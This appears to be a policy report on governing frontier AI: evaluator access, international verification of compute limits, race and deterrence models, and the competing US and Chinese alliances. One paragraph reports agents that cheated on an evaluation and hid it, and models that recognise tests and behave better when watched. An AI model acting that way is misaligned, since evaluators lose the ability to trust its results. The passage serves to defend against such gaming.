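Developers fear that outsiders will carry their secrets to competitors. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a laboratory considers valuable can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge risk. Some technical methods help. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test that used secure computation, which lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. The calculation took just over a minute. Such methods suit tests with fixed questions better than investigations in which evaluators read messages and interview staff. For those investigations, the rules could let a developer redact details but not block the conclusion that its model had crossed a threshold.

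Good testing is also expensive. Forty runs of a long task cost about four times as much as ten. France's national evaluation institute advises testers with little time or money to start by asking what decision a test will inform, then use light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Sharing tasks would also reduce costs, since one institute could build a simulated network for nine others to use. The cost of testing is small compared with the industry's own spending. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide, or $200 million a year each. That is about two and a half times AISI's apparent budget, though "AI safety" covers much more than testing.

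People will be tempted to game any test that matters. A developer can train a model on published questions or hand over a version that differs from the one it sells. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, and some of the agents in the July breach tried to cheat on their evaluation and hide it. Evaluators can partly prevent this by keeping questions secret and changing them often. MINT Research cites AILuminate, a set of tests whose makers hold questions in reserve for this purpose, and an evaluation in which Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Secret questions do little against a model that can tell any test from real work, so evaluators also need to compare test results with records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, which only the developer can supply.

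Test results can be unfair when outsiders can examine some models much more thoroughly than others. The developers that give the most access may have the most faults on public record, while a secretive one looks safe. Compatible standards, like those Britain and Canada are planning, would let countries with less access rely on tests by others they trust. AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing whose head used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has defined four levels of assurance for audits. Evaluators could publish the assurance level beside every score to show how much they were able to check. Governments could treat a refusal of access as seriously as a failed test.

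## How states could check each other's compliance

Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping its commitments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, says an ideal method would also protect both sides' most important secrets. This is hard for AI because a trained model can be worth billions of dollars and still fit on a few disks. The Call for Control asks for an international institution to "enable verification" but does not specify a method.

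### What there is to check

Governments might promise to keep training runs under a limit, to test models before release, or to pause training altogether. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the checking of any such promise into the same four tasks. The checking state has to confirm that:

1. developers really did the work they declared
2. the declared work followed the rules
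3. the known data centres did no other large-scale work
4. there are no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will do it where the checks are weakest, so a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check. Even perfect records from every known data centre do little to prove compliance if a rival can train a model in an unknown one.

| Promise | What known data centres must show | What could happen elsewhere |
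|---|---|---|
| Training stays under a limit | The chips did no more work on a model than declared | A hidden site trains a larger model |
| Models pass tests before release | The model in use is the one that passed | A hidden site runs an untested model |
| Training stops during a pause | The chips only run existing models, or are off | A hidden site keeps training |

Missiles are easier to count than AI models because each missile takes up space, has one purpose and takes months to build. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes, and chips used to run a model for customers during the day can train a new one at night.

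Inspectors have used instruments to tell similar missiles apart, but nobody has a comparable instrument for telling a dangerous AI model from a harmless one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

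Most proposals count compute. Baker and colleagues also considered electricity, data and algorithms, but electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to track easily. Advanced chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. However, compute measures the size of a training run, not what the finished model can do.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published their report, workable approaches exist, but detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which unlike data centres do not stay in one place, would face severe political difficulties.

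### How many chips a limit allows

Researchers often use Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, as a unit of computing power. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic figure is about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, then takes:

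5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds

1.25 × 10¹² ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 14.5 million chip-days

14.5 million chip-days ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 145 days

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would make training illegal above a set amount of compute: 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in two. The table shows how long groups of H100s would take to reach these limits and the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used in the example.

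| Training compute | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |

To enforce a compute limit of 10²⁷ operations, governments would only need to watch the world's largest data centres. For a limit of 10²⁴, they would have to find every group of a thousand chips, and probably smaller ones.

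Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest limit on training compute, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than people could plausibly cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained by January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover new training runs of that size.

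MIRI's draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. This cap would make the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP hard to break, because 16 H100s would take about five years to reach it. The same chips could reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in only 18 days, so the cap would do little to enforce that limit.

### Declarations and whistleblowers

The least intrusive step is for companies to declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. The checking state still needs other evidence to expose a lie, but it can compare that evidence with the declarations. Requiring declarations also makes any undeclared data centre a violation, whatever it is used for.

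Declarations of ownership reveal much less to a rival than declarations of use, which could include weights and training code. Ownership data could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Some domestic laws already require declarations. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. No agreement requires the United States and China to make similar declarations to each other.

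Whistleblowers can expose a false declaration, and a report is more likely when more people know about the secret project. If 500 people know and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. With 50 people, it drops to 22%. The real chance could be much lower in a country where everyone fears the same punishment, since their decisions would no longer be independent. Developers increasingly use AI to do research, so a future project might need fewer people who could report it.

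A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, and the governments behind the Paris Call have already promised confidential channels. Baker and colleagues write that such a programme's effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation involves and how loyal they remain. The main risk to the inspected country is that an employee hands over trade secrets along with the evidence, which is a reason to limit such programmes to specific violations.

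Inspectors could also interview researchers. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so an interview programme would be feasible. Intelligence agencies will gather information in any case, but a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to share its proof with anyone else.

### Satellites and electricity records

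A satellite can photograph a data centre without the host country's permission, and cooling equipment is the best clue. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. Such a site fits into about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American data showing that only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

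Cooling equipment does not distinguish smaller data centres from other buildings. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre container. An image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. The 10 MW figure depends on that one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

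Electricity records have much the same problem, and inspectors would need the local utility's cooperation to get them. A constant load of 10 MW is unusual, but smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have one too. The United States alone has 137 known mining sites with more than 10,000 MW of combined capacity. A load of 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 chips, does not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers.

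Both methods are available now, but they reveal little beyond a site's location and size, which rivals often know already, and they don't show what the chips are doing. They also work much less well when the owner is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 chips, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. A site at the top of that range could finish the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in five months.

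### Chip registers and location checks

A register would follow each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre. Only a few companies make the chips, their memory and the machines that print the chips, so inspectors would have only a handful of places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough for new chips, even at a low limit, because nobody could build a factory for frontier chips in secret today.

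Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only about 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If one owner held all of these, which is very unlikely, the chips could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. MIRI researchers argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so it doesn't go away as new, registered chips outnumber the old ones.

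A location check can show whether a registered chip has moved. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a reply within that time proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. An owner can add a delay to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the key.

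The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the act in 2026, and the Senate's defence bill includes a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Washington could use such a system to track exported chips, but Beijing could not use it to check chips in the United States. An international framework would need checks in both directions, which would show each side how much computing power the other has and where it is.

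Some people object to registers as surveillance, including in the debate over Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race. Plan A requires chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and it eventually lets each government halt the other's chips remotely. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates the makers and sellers of addictive medicines in much the same way. The comparison is fair for registration and inspection but weaker for the remote halt, because foreign governments cannot shut down American makers or sellers of medicines.

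### Hardware that records workloads

To find out what a chip computes, inspectors need a record from the chip or from equipment beside it. A record from the chip depends on secure boot, which lets the chip start only with approved software. That software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a key that the chip's owner can't read.

Another feature, Confidential Computing, is a form of secure computation built into the hardware. A Chinese inspector could use it to test an American model and learn only whether the model passed. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. Each government would also have to trust evidence produced by chips from the other's suppliers, which would be difficult.

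Equipment placed beside the chips avoids part of this problem and can work with older chips. Network taps copy the data passing between chips, and sensors measure how much power the chips use. Inspectors use the power readings to estimate how much work the chips did in total, then check whether the declared jobs add up to that total.

Inspectors also need to know that the declared jobs are genuine. During training, the developer would save regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors would pick random intervals between snapshots and rerun the training from the start of each one to see whether they reach the next snapshot. This sampling is much better at catching a large secret project than a small one. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals, 30 random checks would find at least one false interval about 96% of the time, but if it had falsified one in a thousand, they would find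 one only 3% of the time.

The repeated runs would need a computer that both sides trust with the weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, even if the two sides have no processor that both trust. The record would provide the raw evidence for later checks, but the method doesn't address undeclared chips.

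Proving that a developer is using the model that passed its tests is a separate problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that can prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular reply. The developer first commits to the model's weights by publishing a kind of fingerprint of them, and each proof refers to that fingerprint without revealing the weights. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, takes about 17 seconds.

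Producing the proofs is the most demanding step, taking roughly 72 times as much computing as ordinary replies. A developer could instead prove a random sample of its replies. Proving one in a thousand would add about 7% to its computing, and the sample would be convincing as long as an outsider chose it after the replies were generated. FlashProve covers replies but not training, and Anthropic does not guarantee that the code people run matches the design its team proved correct.

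Most of this equipment is still at the research stage. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on it as a small group. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* is more optimistic and says compliance with rules on AI development can be checked, but the company develops verification technology and would benefit from demand for it. American and Chinese researchers have begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares approaches that use human oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, and concludes that they vary in maturity and need more testing.

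### Inspectors on site

Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips, look for tampering with cameras and sensors, and confirm that machines stay off when they should. MIRI's draft gives inspectors continuous physical access at first, on the grounds that reliable checks probably require it. Several other proposals add challenge inspections, visits at short notice to places where inspectors suspect a violation.

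Inspectors can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a model or answering questions, so they depend on the recording equipment for that. They also can't visit a site they don't know about. On-site inspection reveals more to a rival than any other method in this list. Inspectors could learn a building's layout, suppliers and security, and some data centres also do military work. No international corps of AI inspectors exists today, although governments could train one faster than engineers could finish tamper-proof chips.

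A complete shutdown is much easier to inspect than a partial one because inspectors don't need to work out what the chips are computing. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, argues in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Until then, a verified pause would also stop many services already in use, so states would be giving up far more than if they paused only training.

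### How a fixed limit erodes

A limit on training compute becomes easier to evade as developers learn to do more with less. MIRI's authors use a rate of three, meaning that developers need a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability. For a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start:

| Time | Compute for the same capability | On 100,000 H100s | On 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
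| Start | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145 days | 1,447 days |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 48 days | 482 days |
| After two years | 0.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 days | 161 days |

After two years, a site barely large enough for satellites to find reliably could train, in about five months, a model that originally needed 100,000 chips for nearly as long. The training run would also stay well under a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Faster chips make such sites harder to find, because the same compute fits into a smaller building.

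The rate of three is uncertain. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to fourteen months. Across that interval, the compute needed would be divided by between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. After two years, the original 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have fallen to between 0.18 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁶. The paper measured how well models up to 2023 predict text, and the rate for today's agents could be different.

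Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Inspectors would have almost no warning of a jump that size during an agreement.

Members could respond by lowering the limit every year. Each cut would bring more data centres under inspection, and after enough cuts inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which even MIRI's proposal treats as unacceptable. The proposal would instead restrict research into better training methods. This would slow the advances that weaken the limit, but governments would have to monitor what scientists study and publish, which would be difficult because discoveries are far easier to hide than data centres.

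Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on a specific capability can last indefinitely. They would use verification mainly at the frontier, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This goal is more modest than MIRI's, but inspectors could meet it with a threshold high enough to exempt most data centres. The approach would not satisfy people who think some capabilities have no adequate defence.

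### Scattered training and published weights

Developers normally train an AI model in one building or a few close together, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Researchers are developing methods that need less communication, so that distant sites can train one model together. Satellites would struggle to identify a site with only 1,000 chips, yet a hundred such sites have as much computing power as one with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that such distributed training could make verification much harder.

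Baker and colleagues count all chips under one owner's control as a single group, wherever they are. A register that followed this rule would still work if an owner spread chips across several sites, because inspectors could add up the total. The sites would also leave traces, such as a maintenance workforce and regular traffic between them. But a group of owners who cooperated in secret would be harder to recognise than a single owner.

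During training, open-weight models are no harder to check than closed ones. After publication they are easier to check in one respect, because a tester can download the weights and use a digital fingerprint to confirm that they are the official version. But further training often takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so someone else might give a copy new and dangerous skills without ever using a large group of chips. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for this further training. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in six months, and many useful changes need much less compute.

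Monitoring large-scale compute can't enforce a ban on modifying published weights. Members that want to control a dangerous open-weight model have to act before the developer publishes it.

### Nuclear and arms-control inspection

Many of these ideas come from the IAEA's nuclear inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip registers to the agency's accounts of nuclear material, power monitoring to its environmental samples, and restrictions on chip-making equipment to those on uranium enrichment. It also notes significant limits to each comparison.

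One limit of the comparison with nuclear inspections is that physics fixes the amount of material a bomb needs. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. The amount of compute needed for a dangerous AI system shrinks by two-thirds every year, so an AI inspectorate would have to keep track of ever smaller quantities.

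The International Atomic Energy Agency is an imperfect model for checking compliance because it mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily and at places they choose. A framework for frontier AI would have to inspect the leading countries most closely. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better comparison because the two sides inspected each other directly. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. However, those inspections covered missiles, bombers and warheads, which, unlike AI, have few civilian uses.

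AI resembles biology in that the same equipment and skills serve peaceful and military purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a large secret weapons programme.

Negotiators have also failed when the instruments were fairly good. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. As War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive checks.

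The essay predicts that this conflict will be sharper for AI. Better analysis software would help inspectors find violations, but it would also let them infer more secrets from the same data, so the inspected state would want to release less. The essay describes a smaller bargain, in which each side declares large training runs in advance and accepts monitoring of them, as more plausible than a cap. Both sides could continue development with less reason to fear a surprise. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would still have little reason to join.

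The IAEA also can't punish violations. It reports them to governments and the UN Security Council, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that enforcement is difficult when relations between major powers are tense. The council could do little to enforce an AI agreement against the United States and China, the two most important countries, because both have a veto. If one violated the agreement, the other would have to rely mainly on its own response, such as trade sanctions or a return to full-speed development.

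### How long a pause could hold

A state can only respond to a secret restart if it finds out in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a pause between two countries to calculate how long the follower would take to catch up if it secretly restarted. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months.

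The less time there is, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the cost of monitoring exceeds what a country gains from the pause. Halving that cost extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the pause not worth starting. The pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years.

Those figures depend on assumed values for each country's gains and on computing power that doubles every six months, so the exact months mean little. The mechanism behind them is more convincing. A pause that allowed unlimited purchases of new chips would become harder to police every month, even if nobody cheated. A cap on new chips should slow that down.

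In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the United States to speed up work on verification technology now, although they are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. This work would keep an agreement possible without committing anyone to it. Baker and colleagues say that the recording devices need substantial research before they can withstand a determined state, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation.

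## Why governments join, hold out or hedge

A government that could verify every promise would still have to decide whether it wanted an agreement. For the United States and China, that decision depends mainly on how dangerous they think fast development is and how much they value a lead. Countries with no lead to protect also have to consider what the United States and China offer their partners.

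### Racing or pacing

A state races when it lets its developers advance as fast as they can. It paces when it slows them down so that safety work can keep up. Pacing pays if:

fall in the chance of disaster × cost of a disaster > value of the lead given up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would do a state 100 units of harm and that a lead would bring it 10 units of benefit. The state then gains from pacing only if pacing cuts the risk of disaster by more than 10 percentage points. It would race if pacing cut the risk from 8% to 2%, which prevents 6 units of expected harm, but would pace if the risk fell from 20% to 2%, which prevents 18.

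Nobody can measure the chance of disaster well enough to know which side of that line the world is on. People also disagree about the value of a lead. Those who expect the winner to permanently dominate its rivals value a lead very highly. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) instead compares AI competition to a marathon and measures a country's success as its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that view, a country that reaches a capability first and then suffers a series of accidents could end up behind a more careful rival.

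Now suppose there are two such states. If either one races, it creates the full risk, because the danger comes from the most advanced system. A state that races alone gains 10 from its lead, and the other loses 10.

| Invented payoffs | Racing brings an 8% risk | Racing brings a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace (2% risk) | −2 each | −2 each |
| One races alone | Racer +2, other −18 | Racer −10, other −30 |
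| Both race | −8 each | −20 each |

At 8%, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with −8 when they could have had −2 by pacing. At 20%, they face what game theorists call a trust game. A state prefers to pace if it is sure the other will, because −2 is better than −10, but it prefers to race if it expects the other to race, because −20 is better than −30.

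In the trust game, a state will pace only if it is sure enough that the other state will too. The confidence it needs equals the value of the lead divided by the saving from joint pacing, which here is 10 ÷ 18, or about 56%. If the lead were worth 15, the state would need to be 83% sure. Inspections could provide much of that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if a state that detects cheating can respond quickly enough, or punish heavily enough, to cancel the cheater's gain.

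In the table, each state's choice is independent of the other's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that when a country races, its opponents become more likely to race. If the other state will always copy, the choice is between −2 and −8, and even the states in the 8% column should pace. But a government can count on being copied only if its rival can see what it does.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that decide whether to pause work on superintelligence. One state starts ahead, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they take from surveys of experts. They find four possible situations:

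- Both states prefer to pause.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other.
- The leader pauses, but the follower races to overtake it.

A joint pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning the AI race is smaller, or when it is moderately uncertain whether anyone can build the system at stake. American opponents of a pause most fear that China, which is behind, could use the time to catch up.

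Roussel and colleagues concede that there is little room for a pause now, but they think that room is growing because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. Their evidence is largely open letters and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to what Trump or Xi believes. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and one of its authors is Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

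### Rivals and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

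A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. It also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when:

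s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The table gives the results of the paper's formulas for μ = 2 under different conditions.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
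| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In these cases, more rivals usually make a disaster more likely, and less enmity between teams lowers the risk or leaves it at zero. However, when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can slightly reduce the danger, because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team without that information can't tell whether cutting corners is worthwhile.

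Nobody knows μ or e for real developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also omits most of what a framework is meant to do. It assumes that teams choose their safety level once, that the first to finish takes the whole prize, and that no team can slow down in response to another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that modelling a race that unfolds over time would be a natural refinement.

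*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. In the paper's main type of equilibrium, firms always race if the risk is low. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research favours pacing. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

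Information is therefore dangerous in the 2013 model, where a team that learns its rival is close can only take more risks. It is helpful in the 2026 model, where a team can also see its rival slow down and do the same. A framework that published rankings of national capabilities without any promise of restraint could make a race worse, but the same information could help hold an agreement together.

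*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop racing for good but fear that the other never will. Both race until disaster if trust is low, though two rational firms rarely do if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection of whether the other firm has stopped can at first make an early stop less likely, because each would rather wait for proof. An agreement to stop on the same date could weaken the temptation to wait.

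Both of these papers model profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Experiments suggest real people are less calculating. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe development, so attitudes to risk did not explain it alone. Participants who chose unsafe development put only themselves at risk, whereas an AI disaster could also harm the rival, so the result is only weak evidence about governments.

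### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival gain permanent dominance through it. The sabotage would start with covert interference in training runs and escalate, if necessary, to attacks on data centres. Each side would expect this and hold back. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

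Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike before a rival's AI project succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the threat is credible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They want states to make the threat safer by agreeing on graduated responses, discussing which projects would provoke an attack, and letting each other verify their activities. The main red line would be fully automated AI research.

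The threat depends on knowing how close the rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 because better algorithms had reduced the computing power it needed. A state that watched only chips could miss such an advance, or wrongly conclude that a large chip order meant for a national cloud service was the start of a dangerous project.

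False alarms would be common if real emergencies were rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5% chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year. An intelligence agency raises the alarm 90% of the time if the rival is close, and 10% of the time if it isn't. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the rival really is close is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. A government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

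Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. That is fair, but it supports better monitoring more than sabotage. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as it would if an attack ended it, so the threat may not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a determined state would have to devote resources to protecting its project, which would slow it down. However, hiding and fortifying data centres would also make them harder to inspect, which would hinder verification.

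Other RAND researchers propose ways to make a breakthrough less frightening to the side that doesn't have it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the country's AI systems more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. A state that expects to survive a rival's success has less reason to attack early. In the invented example, resilience would make a lead less valuable, which would also make pacing easier.

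Most of the countries behind the Call for Control would gain little from deterrence, because they could not sabotage an American or Chinese project and would suffer in any conflict that sabotage caused. Deterrence is more useful for giving the United States and China a reason to accept inspections, since each would want to prove that it was not about to take a step that would provoke sabotage.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

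Governments outside the two leading countries can join a safety framework, but they also have offers from Washington and Beijing. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power among trusted partners. Its early members included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and India joined in February 2026. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025 to give countries a say in AI standards and spread access to the technology. WAICO has 29 founding members, including Pakistan and Russia.

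Kazakhstan has joined both the American and Chinese groups. Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026) reports that the country's AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, then to Shanghai three weeks later to sign up as a founder of WAICO. Kazakhstan can offer minerals and cheap electricity. It has an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and Chinese investment there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. It also signed the Call for Control, a Nordic initiative, and made all three commitments within about three months.

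The US State Department has warned against this kind of hedging, Fortune reported. The department says a country cannot play a real part in projects that promote "a competing vision for super intelligence" and still count as a trusted member of Pax Silica. WAICO is the obvious target, but because Washington opposes a global regulator, an official could also apply the phrase to the international institution that the Call for Control proposes exploring. Australia and Singapore signed the Call before the warning was reported in October, so their signatures don't show how Pax Silica's members will respond to it.

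Other countries are trying to keep both options open. According to Business Standard, Indonesia has joined WAICO but wants to work with both sides, and Singapore is considering WAICO membership. Saudi Arabia's Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model, and the kingdom buys Nvidia chips. China has funded projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries.

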